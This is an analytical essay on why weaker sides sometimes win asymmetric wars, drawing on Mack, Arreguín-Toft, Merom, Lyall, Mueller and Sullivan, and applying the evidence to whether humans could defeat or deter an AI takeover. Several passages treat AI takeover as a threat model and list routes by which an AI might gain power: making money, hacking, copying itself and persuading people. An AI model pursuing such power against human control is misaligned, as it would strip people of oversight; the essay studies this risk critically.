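# How weaker sides win by caring more, and whether humans could do so against a capable AI

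## What counts as a weak side winning

An asymmetric conflict is a war between two sides with very unequal material power, meaning the population, armed forces, industry and other physical resources available to each side. The stronger side usually wins, but it loses more often than the size of the gap would suggest. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the strong side won 71.5 per cent and the weak side 28.5 per cent.

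Arreguín-Toft wrote that only two scholars had offered a general explanation for why weaker sides win. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weaker side has more at stake and so can outlast its opponent. Arreguín-Toft himself argues that the outcome depends more on how the two sides' strategies interact, and that the weak can fight in ways that make the strong side's power count for less. Together, the two explanations suggest a hopeful argument about artificial intelligence. If outnumbered armies have beaten great powers, perhaps humans could beat, or at least deter, an AI that plans better than they do. Whether that follows depends first on what "weak" and "winning" mean in research on wars, and on whether they mean the same thing when one side is an AI.

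The weak side's share of wins has also risen. It was 11.8 per cent in 1800–49, 20.5 per cent in 1850–99, 34.9 per cent in 1900–49 and 51.2 per cent in 1950–99. Each period has few wars, so judging a single war differently in the last period would move its figure by more than two percentage points. But a few doubtful judgements could not account for the rise from 4 wins in 34 wars to 22 in 43. Since Arreguín-Toft applied the same threshold of inequality throughout, the gap in power cannot be the whole explanation. Other possible causes he discusses include the rifles, mortars and machine guns that the Second World War left behind in Asia and Africa, and the growing belief that nations should govern themselves.

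### How unequal the sides are

"Strong" and "weak" describe a side only in relation to a particular opponent. Italy in 1935 was weak beside the Soviet Union and strong beside Ethiopia. To measure the gap, Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halves the strong side's product, because great powers usually have other commitments and cannot send everything they have to one war. A war counts as asymmetric if the result is at least five times the weak side's product:

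(strong side's population × its armed forces) ÷ 2 ≥ 5 × (weak side's population × its armed forces)

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in an article with the same title as the book, calculates the ratio for Vietnam. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million and 256,000. Multiplying population by armed forces gives an American product roughly 100 times the North Vietnamese one, and halving it leaves a ratio of about 50 to 1. He gives 49 to 1 for the two countries alone and about 53 to 1 once he adds the allies that sent combat troops. The United States never committed half its people and soldiers to Vietnam, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the ratio is meant to measure what a side could have used.

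Multiplying two quantities makes the ratios look more lopsided than the armies were. Fifty to one here means about ten times the people and ten times the soldiers. A side meets the five-to-one threshold with a little over three times as many of each, which is a large advantage but does not make the weaker side's position hopeless.

The measure also leaves out wealth and technology. Arreguín-Toft omits national income because nobody kept the figures before the 1920s, and technology because he treats it as something that multiplies power rather than as part of it. He expects the resulting distortions to be marginal, but his own cases give some reason for doubt. He lists the Second Opium War of 1856–60, the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 and the Six-Day War of 1967 as wars that the strong side failed to win. Britain and France won the first, Japan the second and Israel the third, so each must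 be the weak side in his data, as they were by headcount. But it would be odd to explain the Anglo-French march on Beijing by saying that the invaders had more at stake than the Qing dynasty. Some of the 28.5 per cent are wars like these, in which the smaller side had better weapons, training or organisation, and they do not support the idea that caring more wins wars.

Two other choices limit how widely the figures apply. Arreguín-Toft counts only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people a year in battle, and says only that similar dynamics "may" apply to terrorism, trade wars and labour disputes. He also leaves out the few wars in which the balance of forces shifted sharply towards equality before the end. The balance might shift in this way in a conflict with an AI, because the AI's resources could grow quickly during the conflict.

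### Stake, sensitivity to costs and resolve

A side's stake, or interest, is how much it values winning compared with losing. Its sensitivity to losses is how heavily it weighs each loss of soldiers, money, time or political support. Its resolve is its readiness to keep accepting losses for a goal. Resolve rises with the stake and falls with sensitivity to losses, so two sides with the same stake can differ in resolve.

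Suppose two states are fighting over a province that each values at 100 in some common unit. The first state's leaders control the press and face no voters, and they count every thousand soldiers killed as a loss of 5. The second state's leaders have an election coming and count the same thousand as a loss of 10. If each state will accept losses up to the value of the province, the first will fight until it has lost 20,000 soldiers and the second will stop at 10,000. The first state has twice the resolve of the second, even though both value the province equally.

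An interest asymmetry exists when one side has far more at stake than the other. Arreguín-Toft uses "interest" and "resolve" interchangeably, reasoning that high interest always brings high resolve. Treating the two as the same may do little harm when both sides are governments, which tend to care about the same kinds of losses. It is less safe with an AI, which might place only a modest value on winning but be so indifferent to its losses that it never has a reason to stop.

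### What winning means

A weak side can win by destroying its enemy's ability to fight, as the Cuban rebels did when they brought down the government in 1959. It can also win by making the enemy withdraw. On Arreguín-Toft's reading of Vietnam, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the United States left in 1973 because its public had turned against the war. By a still lower standard, a weak side wins if it survives the strong side's attempt to destroy or subdue it.

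Arreguín-Toft gives each war one of two results, and he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. The Korean War, which ended in an armistice close to where it had begun, therefore counts as a weak-side win, as does the war that ended with the fall of Havana. Survival alone does not always qualify, though. Finland kept its independence in the Winter War of 1939–40 but gave up territory, and he records a win for the Soviet Union. So a "weak-side win" in these data means roughly that the strong side did not get what it fought for, which is a lower bar than most people would assume when they hear that the weak won half the asymmetric wars of the late twentieth century.

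Which side counts as the winner can also depend on when the war is scored. The totals for the four periods add up to the book's overall 28.5 per cent only if Arreguín-Toft scored the two wars after 1999, in Afghanistan and Iraq, as wins for the strong side. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, so Afghanistan would probably now count as a win for the weak side.

An AI takeover occurs when an AI, or many AIs acting together, seizes control from humans against their will. To defeat a takeover, humans would have to keep control or regain it. Surviving under AI rule would be winning only in the weakest sense, because humans would have lost the control they were fighting for.

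### Two kinds of weakness

A side can have less material power than its opponent but more planning ability, meaning skill at predicting, deciding and adapting. North Vietnam was in roughly that position, or at least planned no worse than its enemy. In the early battles between regular units, American firepower repeatedly destroyed North Vietnamese formations. The leadership in Hanoi studied those battles, concluded that it would keep losing them, and moved resources into the guerrilla campaign in the South. Its units also learned to close with American troops so quickly that the Americans could not call in aircraft or artillery without hitting their own men. Arreguín-Toft describes the North as "far more nimble" than the United States in changing its approach, because it had one force trained for conventional battle and another for guerrilla war. He also calls the Tet Offensive of 1968, in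 which the North returned to open battle, premature and disastrous. Despite such mistakes, nothing in the case shows a side beating an opponent that planned better.

Humans would be in that position against a capable AI, meaning one that plans better than the humans who oppose it, whatever material power it has. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, argues that better decision-making is a kind of power. Humans dominate chimpanzees, which are physically stronger, and would defeat them even if the numbers were equal. A chess novice can safely predict who will win a game against a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

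Both comparisons have limits. Chess players start with identical pieces, so chess shows how much planning helps when material is equal. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. Humans control chimpanzees partly through material power, such as rifles and fences, but earlier planning produced it. The chimpanzee comparison is more worrying for humans because it suggests that a lead in planning becomes a lead in material power, given time. AISafety.info lists ways a superhuman AI might gain such power: making money, hacking, copying itself onto other computers, persuading people to work for it, and inventing weapons.

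An early capable AI would have no population and no army, so Arreguín-Toft's formula, which compares the two sides' populations and armies, would rate humanity as infinitely stronger. Humans would then be the strong actor with the worse planners, and past weak-side victories would, if anything, be a precedent for the AI winning. Humans might become the weak actor in the usual sense later, if the AI had acquired factories, machines and human helpers, but by then they would be behind in both material strength and planning.

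Comparisons with war also become less useful when one side is vastly stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies theories of the causes of war to conflict between humans and AI, but only for AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks a much weaker system would pose little risk. For a vastly stronger one, he thinks a strategic model would apply no better than it does to people stepping on anthills, because the AI's losses from fighting shrink towards nothing as the gap widens. Some researchers expect AI to move beyond roughly human-level power quickly. Ajeya Cotra, of the research nonprofit METR, wrote in 2026 that if AI systems enter a feedback loop of improving AI research, the resulting systems will "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones quotes her in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.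 Should they be?* (2026) and adds that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, with humans still central to the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes fast progress, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes a weakness in judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

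### The argument about AI

The hopeful argument has four premises.

1. Caring more helps the weak: a side with far more at stake can make up for a large disadvantage in power.
2. Humanity would care more about the outcome than the AI would.
3. Humans could wear the AI down, so that it gave up before it had won.
4. Humans could choose the terms of the contest even though they were the less capable planners.

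Conclusion: humans would defeat an attempted takeover, or the prospect of defeat would deter the AI from attempting one.

Only the first premise is about wars that have happened, and the win rates give it limited support. They show that the side with less material power sometimes wins, but not that it wins because it cares more. They are also far from establishing the conclusion, since humans would lose to an AI about seven times in ten if they did only as well as the average weak side since 1800.

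The second and third premises have to hold together. As the example of two states fighting over a province shows, resolve keeps a side in a war, and a low stake produces low resolve only if that side minds its losses. An AI that cared less than humanity did but was also hard to hurt might outlast everyone. Whether humans could win by caring more could therefore depend on what kind of opponent the AI turned out to be. Goldstein mentions a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, and a union or government of different AIs bound by some agreement. A union or government of AIs might have factions that tire of a war, as the American public did. It is harder to see what would have the same effect inside a single agent.

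The fourth premise has the least support from the cases, because Hanoi chose its terms with planners at least as good as Washington's. The conclusion makes two separate claims, that humans could defeat a takeover attempt and that they could deter one. They could defeat an attempt that the AI had wrongly expected to succeed. To deter one, they would need the AI to see in advance that it would probably fail, and to care enough about failing to hold back.

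## How caring more can wear down a stronger opponent

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000 men. When the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000, and by 1954 it had lost. The United States later sent about half a million and also had to withdraw. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asked how industrial powers that had once conquered such countries easily could now lose to them with far larger forces, despite a still overwhelming lead in weapons and wealth.

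He split the problem into why the strong side failed to destroy the weak one and why it then withdrew. He mostly took the weak side's survival as given and tried to explain the withdrawal. His explanation is the main support for the premise that caring more helps the weak side.

### From a safe homeland to a withdrawal

Algerian guerrillas could kill French soldiers in Algeria, but they could not land an army in France. Even if they had destroyed every French unit in Algeria, the government in Paris could have raised more and shipped them over. A weak side in this position cannot take away its enemy's means of fighting, so it can win only if the enemy stops using them.

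The same fact makes the stakes unequal. People under occupation are fighting what Mack calls a "total" war, because losing it means foreign rule. For the occupier, whose own survival is safe, the war is "limited". In his view, the asymmetry in interests therefore follows from the asymmetry in power, since only one side can threaten the other's existence.

In a total war, people mostly agree on priorities. When Britain faced Nazi Germany, it suspended elections, formed a coalition government and put military needs first. In a limited war, the army has to compete for money and attention with whatever else the government, its ministries and its supporters want. The government may have to raise taxes or conscript young men, and inflation usually follows. People who would accept all this to save their country question the war's purpose when the country is in no danger, and so do the soldiers.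 Mack thinks that even moral judgement depends on how much is at stake. He contrasts the protests against napalm and defoliants in Vietnam with the lack of outrage in Britain over the firebombing of Dresden. He overstates the contrast, since Bishop George Bell condemned the bombing of German cities in the House of Lords in 1944. However, Bell had no mass movement behind him.

The result is political attrition, in which the stronger side gradually loses its political ability to go on fighting while its army remains undefeated. Mack means that the balance between factions shifts until the government cannot continue the war, not that the whole country tires together or that its leaders come to see the war as a mistake. Leaders grant the rebels' demands, he writes, "because they have no choice". The quarrel over the war also becomes a burden, because it takes up time that politicians wanted for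 other things.

A made-up example shows how this differs from one ruler weighing losses against gains. Suppose a parliament has three factions of equal size, which value winning at 100, 40 and 10 in some common unit. When losses from the war pass 10, the third faction wants to leave, but the other two outvote it. When losses pass 40, the second faction also wants to leave and the war loses its majority, although the first faction still values victory at more than twice the losses. The weaker side therefore does not have to persuade the most committed faction, because how long its opponent fights depends on how the stake is spread across the opponent's home front, meaning the people and factions whose support or labour it needs to fight.

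A weak side with a lot at stake keeps fighting through losses that would otherwise make it surrender, while the strong side's much smaller losses become divisive because it has little at stake. The strong side's low stake matters more, because a weak side that cared just as much would have far less to exploit if its enemy were also fighting for survival.

### What the weak side has to do

Mack argues that the weak side must keep "a minimum degree of invulnerability" to avoid defeat, and that to win it must also keep inflicting losses on its opponent.

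To meet the first condition, the weaker side needs a sanctuary, a place or situation in which the stronger side cannot find or destroy it. Guerrillas may hide among villagers who support them, and urban fighters may hide in the crowds of a city. North Vietnamese forces used the forests and mountains along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, their supply route into the South. A side with a high stake still needs a sanctuary. The Sudanese army that attacked the British in the open at Omdurman in 1898 had everything to lose, and modern weapons cut it down. Mack concludes that the weak side must refuse to fight on the enemy's terms, but he says little about how it can do so.

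The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because dead soldiers and wrecked equipment matter little unless they cause political trouble for the enemy. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, defeated a force that made up only 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina. The United States was by then paying for most of the war, and France had the means to replace its losses. But the defeat was such a shock that the French government could no longer mobilise more troops.

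The weak side also gains when its enemy sends reinforcements. An occupying army can either spread out to control territory, which leaves small units open to attack, or concentrate and leave territory unguarded. More soldiers would solve this problem but add to the war's burden at home, while withdrawing soldiers to calm the public makes the military problem worse. Mack takes this dilemma from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap, who both planned for long wars. It explains why a side that would lose any large battle can sensibly try to provoke its enemy into escalating.

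### Algeria

In November 1954, a few days after the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt, the French interior minister François Mitterrand rejected talks, saying "the only negotiation is war". France governed Algeria as part of its own territory and had many European settlers there. Its early repression turned most of the Muslim population against French rule, which the FLN had been unable to do. France eventually deployed 400,000 men. It also offered concessions, but each came after the rebels had raised their demands.

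In 1957 General Jacques Massu's troops won the Battle of Algiers, destroying the FLN's organisation in the capital. Mack describes the victory as unambiguous and says the FLN never regained the military initiative. Yet France left in 1962, after President Charles de Gaulle, with overwhelming support from French voters, had granted all the FLN's original demands and more. The torture Massu's men used to win the battle had helped start the opposition at home, but Mack thinks most of that opposition came from France's own losses rather than from the harm done to Algerians. Engelhardt (1992), in *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency*, puts those losses at 20,386 French dead and 55 billion francs. He also cites the historian Alistair Horne's judgement that France had "virtually won on the ground" by 1961 and lost the war at home.

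The settlers stood to lose their property and privileges, so for them the war was close to total, and they and their allies in the army fought de Gaulle's policy to the end. Part of the army attempted a coup against him, and the French army's last task in the war was to hunt down the OAS, a terrorist group of diehard settlers. The people on the French side who cared most were a minority who could not make the rest of France keep fighting. Algeria is good evidence that battlefield success does not decide a war of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the balance of power determines how much each side has at stake, because in 1954 French ministers regarded Algeria as part of France.

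### Vietnam

At their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam numbered about 500,000 by Mack's count, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of the American population. Politics kept the United States from using the enormous resources it still had.

The Tet Offensive of early 1968, a wave of communist attacks on cities and bases across South Vietnam, changed those politics. The attackers lost heavily, and American commanders could cite the body count as proof of victory. But President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again, and for the first time Washington refused the military's request for more resources, turning down 200,000 more men even though the military position had worsened. Mack therefore calls Tet a major strategic defeat for the United States. In the war's last years, the army also suffered mutinies, desertion, widespread drug addiction and the murder of officers who sent men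 on dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to leave Vietnam before morale collapsed completely.

The United States had been trying to exhaust its opponent too. Arreguín-Toft notes that American strategy assumed North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South once casualties passed a certain level. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded that reaching that level would have meant something close to genocide. The side that was losing far more people still lasted longer, and the difference in stakes explains this better than anything about the battles does.

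How much the anti-war movement contributed is less clear. Engelhardt cites opinion research showing that Johnson and his successor Richard Nixon could consistently rally public support, whether they were escalating or withdrawing. He also cites a study, based on interviews with their former aides, which concluded that protest put some "constraints" on escalation without deciding policy. Those constraints are enough to support Mack's argument, but not his concluding claim that internal dissent lay behind every forced withdrawal by an outside power.

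One of Mack's own cases contradicts that conclusion. He says the critical factor in the Dutch giving up Indonesia in 1949 was an American threat to cut off their Marshall Plan aid. Britain left Aden in 1967 after losing 57 men, but Engelhardt attributes the withdrawal to Britain's general economic problems rather than to the toll of the fighting. The publisher's summary of Deriglazova's *Great Powers, Small Wars* (2014) also lists economics and international factors, alongside domestic politics, as influences on British decolonisation and the American war in Iraq. A strong side with little at stake may therefore leave for reasons unrelated to anything the weak side does.

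### Three objections

Arreguín-Toft accepts that political attrition happens, but he doubts that it generally explains who wins. His first objection is that a country's power is a poor guide to its interest in winning. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain faced two tiny Boer republics that could not have threatened the British Isles. But British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route past the Cape of Good Hope, and the route on Cape Colony, so the republics had to stay under British control. American leaders reasoned similarly about Vietnam. They thought that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow, and that the United States could not remain leader of the free world if it let that happen. Leaders who think like this may fight as if their country's survival were at stake. Their resolve may also grow during the war, as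 he says it did for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

Mack anticipated part of this. He writes that a strong side may have important interests at stake even when its survival is not, and that the more important they are, the harder it will resist withdrawing. He expects supporters of the war to say that vital interests and national prestige are at stake, and thinks it makes no difference whether this is true. In the long run, the outcome depends on what the war's opponents believe is at stake and how much political weight they have. On that view, Washington stayed in Vietnam for so long because of domino reasoning, and left because that reasoning failed to convince enough other people. Mack also points out that Britain's war in South Africa produced real opposition at home, although Britain won.

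If beliefs matter this much, researchers can't infer the stakes from the balance of power, and the original argument loses its appealing simplicity. The argument can also become circular. If researchers judge a side's stake by how long it fought, they will always find that the strong sides that left cared little and those that stayed cared a lot. To test the argument, they would have to measure the stakes before knowing who won.

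Arreguín-Toft also objects that political attrition takes time, and that the difference in interests does not explain why some wars last long enough for it to work while others end in weeks. Mack's text suggests that guerrillas can make a war last by avoiding open battle. Arreguín-Toft replies that weak sides do not always fight as guerrillas, and that some who do are beaten quickly. Arreguín-Toft seems right. Mack says that the weak must survive to win, but he does not explain which of them will survive.

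The last objection is that the weak side's share of wins has risen since 1800. If the power gap determined the stakes and the stakes determined the winner, that share should have stayed roughly level. Mack can answer that the colonial conquests of the nineteenth century ended too quickly for anyone at home to turn against them. He names the South African War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22 as early exceptions, and both were long, bitter and controversial in Britain. On this account, the potential for division was always there, but over time more weak sides held out long enough to benefit from it.

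That is plausible, but it again relies on survival to explain the result. Arreguín-Toft tries to explain both survival and victory with his own theory, that the weak win when the two sides' strategies are mismatched. He judges Mack's argument weakest where it derives interests from power and strongest where it explains how political vulnerability makes strong sides fail. Caring more therefore helps the weak only if they can already stay in the fight and their opponent's people have been given no convincing reason to go on.

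### Whether only democracies can be worn down

Democracies lost the wars in Algeria and Vietnam, and many writers have concluded that elections and a free press make a strong side vulnerable. Mao thought that countries with legislatures could not bear a war of attrition. The French officer Roger Trinquier saw the same danger and wanted to reorganise all of society at home so that it could not undermine the army.

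Mack thinks this view mistakes the form of the domestic conflict for its cause. Every political system must divide resources, so a limited war that drains them will cause disputes in a dictatorship too, though usually inside the ruling elite. His test case was Portugal, which was still a dictatorship in 1974 and was fighting to keep Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Its citizens could not march against the war, but thousands emigrated. Within the elite, a younger generation of technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew this required ending the fighting in Africa. Soon after Mack finished the article, a military coup brought down the regime, and the new government of General António de Spínola abandoned the belief that Portugal could win. Mack added a conclusion saying the coup tended to support his argument.

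Portugal also shows how much longer a dictatorship may hold out. By 1968 it was spending 6 per cent of its national income on the African wars, twice the share that the United States was spending in Vietnam, and in proportion to population it lost five times as many soldiers. Engelhardt, who gives these figures, stresses that disillusioned veterans of those wars led the coup. The regime had ignored the costs of the wars, but it depended on the obedience of the soldiers who bore them, so they could remove it without a vote. An AI might not depend on anyone in this way.

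In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), the political scientist Gil Merom argues that democracies lose because they "find it extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence and brutality" to what victory requires (quoted in Arreguín-Toft's 2005 review of the book). Articulate citizens, many of them from the educated middle class, object both to the deaths of their own soldiers and to the cruelty of the methods, and democratic institutions give them the means to be heard. In his view, other kinds of state are not prone to lose small wars. Unlike Mack, who traces the strong side's trouble to how little it has at stake, Merom traces it to what its society will not tolerate, which would make political attrition a weakness of democracies in particular.

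Merom's evidence comes from France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. Richard Norton (2005), reviewing the book for the *Naval War College Review*, finds it convincing on all three. But all three are defeats, and Norton points to Malaya in the 1950s and Greece in the 1940s as apparent counterexamples. He adds that Merom never shows that brutality decided the outcome where great powers did use it. START (2012), a research consortium on terrorism, criticizes Merom in a literature summary for also omitting cases such as the Soviet failure in Afghanistan. A study of only democracies' defeats cannot show whether dictatorships lose just as often.

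Engelhardt compared democracies with non-democracies among ten states that had fought the most and largest wars against insurgents since 1945. The democracies (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) succeeded in 6 of 16 wars, or 37.5 per cent. The Soviet Union, China, Portugal, Cuba and South Africa, which he grouped as non-democracies, succeeded in 3 of 9, or 33 per cent. With so few wars, judging one outcome differently could reverse the order, so these numbers can rule out at most a very large disadvantage for democracies.

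He also found that the democracies won only wars in which few of their own soldiers died. By the figures in his table, an average of about 550 died in the wars that succeeded at least partly, and about 12,700 in those that failed. (The averages in his text are higher, apparently because he divided each total by one war too few.) Nearly all the deaths in the failed wars came from three of them, the French and American wars in Vietnam and the war in Algeria, and without those the contrast is much smaller. The Soviet Union and China won in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Tibet despite losing more lives than the democracies lost in any war on his list except those three.

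In those victories, Moscow and Beijing were fighting to hold land they had absorbed into their own states, while Britain and France mostly fought overseas, which makes a simple comparison problematic. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, argues that democracies typically fight wars of choice as foreign occupiers, while most autocracies face rebellions at home. If democracies lose more often, the reason might therefore be the kind of war they fight rather than their kind of government. He also criticises earlier studies for looking overwhelmingly at democracies alone.

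To correct for both problems, Lyall assembled a dataset of insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 that included autocracies. He then used matching, a statistical method, to compare wars fought by democracies with wars fought by autocracies that were similar in other measured respects. He found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured, but this is a much better test than three chosen defeats or a table of 25 wars, and it is strong evidence against Merom's argument. The result fits Mack's view that the structure of the war matters more than the type of government, but it does not show that a low stake makes strong sides lose, because Lyall compared governments and not stakes.

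Democracies may still differ from autocracies in when they stop fighting. *Casualties, regime type and the outcomes of wars of occupation* covers the same two centuries and also finds that democracies are no more likely to lose, but that they abandon such wars after significantly fewer casualties. This would make sense if elections and a free press made a government more sensitive to losses without changing how much it had at stake. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) adds that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts, though this may be partly because the wars they win easily end early. Élie Baranets explains some of their defeats differently, according to *How to Lose a War*, Tocqueville21's review of his book. He argues that leaders who lie to the public about their aims lose its trust, and that this happened in Vietnam and Lebanon.

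Democracies could tolerate fewer casualties than autocracies and still lose at the same rate. They may choose easier wars, or autocracies may often lose thousands more soldiers before accepting a defeat that was coming anyway. If the second explanation is right, a weak side can still win by outlasting an autocracy, but it has to survive longer and do more damage first.

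## When caring more has not been enough

Researchers who want to measure resolve without looking at who won usually ask how many of its own people a side is prepared to lose. Steven Rosen's "War Power and the Willingness to Suffer" (1972) treated this willingness as part of power, alongside the ability to do harm. Rosen quoted Ho Chi Minh's prediction that the Americans would kill ten Vietnamese for every soldier they lost and still tire first.

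### Measuring what a side will bear

Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, tried to quantify Vietnamese resolve. According to official American figures, 950,765 communist soldiers were killed between 1965 and 1974, against 46,498 Americans and 220,357 South Vietnamese. The communist figure relied partly on the "body count", which officers had good reason to inflate. In a 1974 survey of army generals who had held commands in the war, 61 per cent called the count "often inflated" and 26 per cent called it reasonably accurate. Pentagon analysts who compared it with captured documents thought it was at least 30 per cent too high. When the journalist Oriana Fallaci told General Giap in 1969 that the Americans put his losses at half a million, he replied, "That's quite exact." Mueller estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 communist soldiers died in the whole war.

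He then divided by population. North Vietnam had about 16 million people in 1960 and the South about 14 million. Mueller assumed that some four million southerners sided with the North, which gave him a population of 20 million and a death rate of 2.5 to 3 per cent. The four million is a guess, and the death rate depends on it. Counting only the North would put the rate above 3 per cent, and counting all Vietnamese would put it between 1.7 and 2 per cent.

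For comparison, Mueller used J. David Singer and Melvin Small's list of 100 international wars since 1816. Of the hundreds of countries that fought in them, very few lost as much as 2 per cent of their pre-war population in battle. He concluded that American planners had made a reasonable mistake when they expected Hanoi to give up. The same figures can also be used to check whether the sides that lost the largest shares of their population won.

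| Side | Battle deaths as a share of pre-war population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War (1932–35) | 5.6% | Won |
| Romania, First World War | 4.7% | On the winning side |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% | Lost |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| France, First World War | 3.3% | Won |
| Bolivia, Chaco War | 3.2% | Lost |
| Vietnamese communists | 2.5–3% | Won |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% | Lost |
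| Austria-Hungary, First World War | 2.3% | Lost |
| Britain, First World War | 2.0% | Won |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% | Lost |

Four of the ten sides that lost 2 per cent or more were defeated anyway. The list omits the most extreme case, Paraguay, because Singer and Small thought its population too small to include in the 1860s. Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1865 to 1870 and was defeated. It may have lost most of its people, though historians dispute the toll.

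Battle deaths are an imperfect measure of resolve, because they depend on how much harm the enemy can do as well as on how much a side will bear. If a country wins in a month, its losses don't show how many deaths it would have tolerated. The Vietnamese figure is also a minimum, since Mueller presumes that the communists would have fought on if their final offensive in 1975 had failed. Even a side that surrenders may not have reached its limit. Japan, for example, surrendered when it faced invasion and had no prospect of winning.

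Mueller's account also makes it harder to infer a side's resolve from what it has at stake. Mack thought the weaker side endures more because it is fighting for survival. But the United States was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi, which could have stopped fighting in the South and kept its own state. Mueller therefore asks why North Vietnam accepted such losses for a goal that was "far from central" to its existence. He draws part of his answer from Konrad Kellen, who studied interviews with prisoners for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kellen found that the prisoners almost uniformly believed in their cause, were convinced they could not lose, and deeply hated the Americans. Their army also ran self-criticism sessions meant to remove the fear of death.

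Mueller may be describing the stake as Washington saw it. Hanoi's leaders had been fighting for a united, independent country since the 1940s, and keeping half of it may have looked to them like defeat. They also seem to have feared an American invasion in the early years. Either their stake was higher than Mueller allows, or belief and organisation gave them more resolve than their stake would suggest. In both cases, an outsider would have found their resolve hard to predict. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state for most of the 1960s, admitted in 1971 that he had underestimated it.

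People with a high stake may also resist little if they see no hope. Mack notes that in Nazi-occupied Europe, most people thought surrender was better than resistance until the war turned against Germany. Communists often led the early resistance because surrender meant death for them.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer has tried to measure resolve more directly. In *Resolve in International Politics* (2016), he treats it as a form of willpower that researchers can study in individuals. He ran laboratory and survey experiments on how people weigh the drawbacks of fighting against those of backing down, and also studied great-power interventions between 1946 and 2003. He found that patience, attitude to risk, self-control and concern for honour help explain who persists. Researchers can measure patience, for example, without knowing how any war ended. The experiments were very unlike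 war, since participants had nothing to lose by persisting, but they support the view that two people with the same stake can differ greatly in resolve.

### What the stronger side is trying to get

Even a perfect measure of resolve would predict little if resolve decided some wars and hardly affected others. Sullivan (2007) argues in *War Aims and War Outcomes* that how much resolve matters depends on what the stronger side wants.

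In 1991, the American-led coalition wanted the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and could force it out whether or not Saddam Hussein agreed. The Soviet Union wanted Afghans to accept the government it supported, and it could win battle after battle without getting that. Sullivan places war aims on a scale from things a state can take by force, such as territory, to a change in the opponent's policy, where "you want the adversary to change his behavior" (quoted in University of Georgia's *Patricia Sullivan, Washington Post*).

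A strong state can predict the losses and expense of a war better when it only has to defeat an army than when it needs the other side to comply. Against an army, they depend mainly on the two sides' military strength, which the state can estimate from troops and weapons. When it needs compliance, they depend on how much punishment the other side will endure, which is much harder to judge. Strong states therefore underestimate them more often when they need compliance, and so enter more wars that they later abandon.

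Imagine a strong state considering two wars. It values winning either at 50 and expects either to cost 35, measured in the same unit. In the first, it wants a piece of territory and is confident that the cost will be between 30 and 40. In the second, it wants a change of policy, and the cost could be anywhere from 10 to 60, with every value equally likely. It will leave either war once its losses reach 50. The state therefore always wins the first war but abandons the second in one case out of five. Its stake and expected losses are the same in both, so the difference comes from the wider range of possible costs in the second.

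Sullivan tested the theory on 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. According to University of Georgia's *power play*, her model included the type of aim, whether the target was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group, and whether either side had an ally. It correctly predicted the outcome of 80 per cent of the conflicts. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 per cent chance in the Gulf War. A 2008 follow-up, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, found that interventions whose aims force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average and succeeded less than half the time.

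The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting victory for the strong side would also be right fairly often, and both wars in the example were long over when Sullivan tested her model. The comparison between aims is more informative, but great powers may care more about the things they take by force. Aims can also change during a war. In 2003, the United States removed Saddam Hussein's government in about three weeks, then spent years trying to get Iraqis to accept a new one. A researcher who coded only one of these aims would record either a quick success or a long struggle, depending on which aim they chose.

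Even so, Sullivan's result helps explain why Vietnam comes up so often in arguments about resolve. The United States wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the war in the South, and only Hanoi could decide to do that, so communist willingness to suffer could directly defeat the American aim. The same willingness would have helped an Iraqi garrison in Kuwait less. Sullivan accepts that resolve and strategy affect the outcome, but her findings suggest that the weak gain most from caring more when the strong need something from them.

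### Strong sides with good reasons to stay

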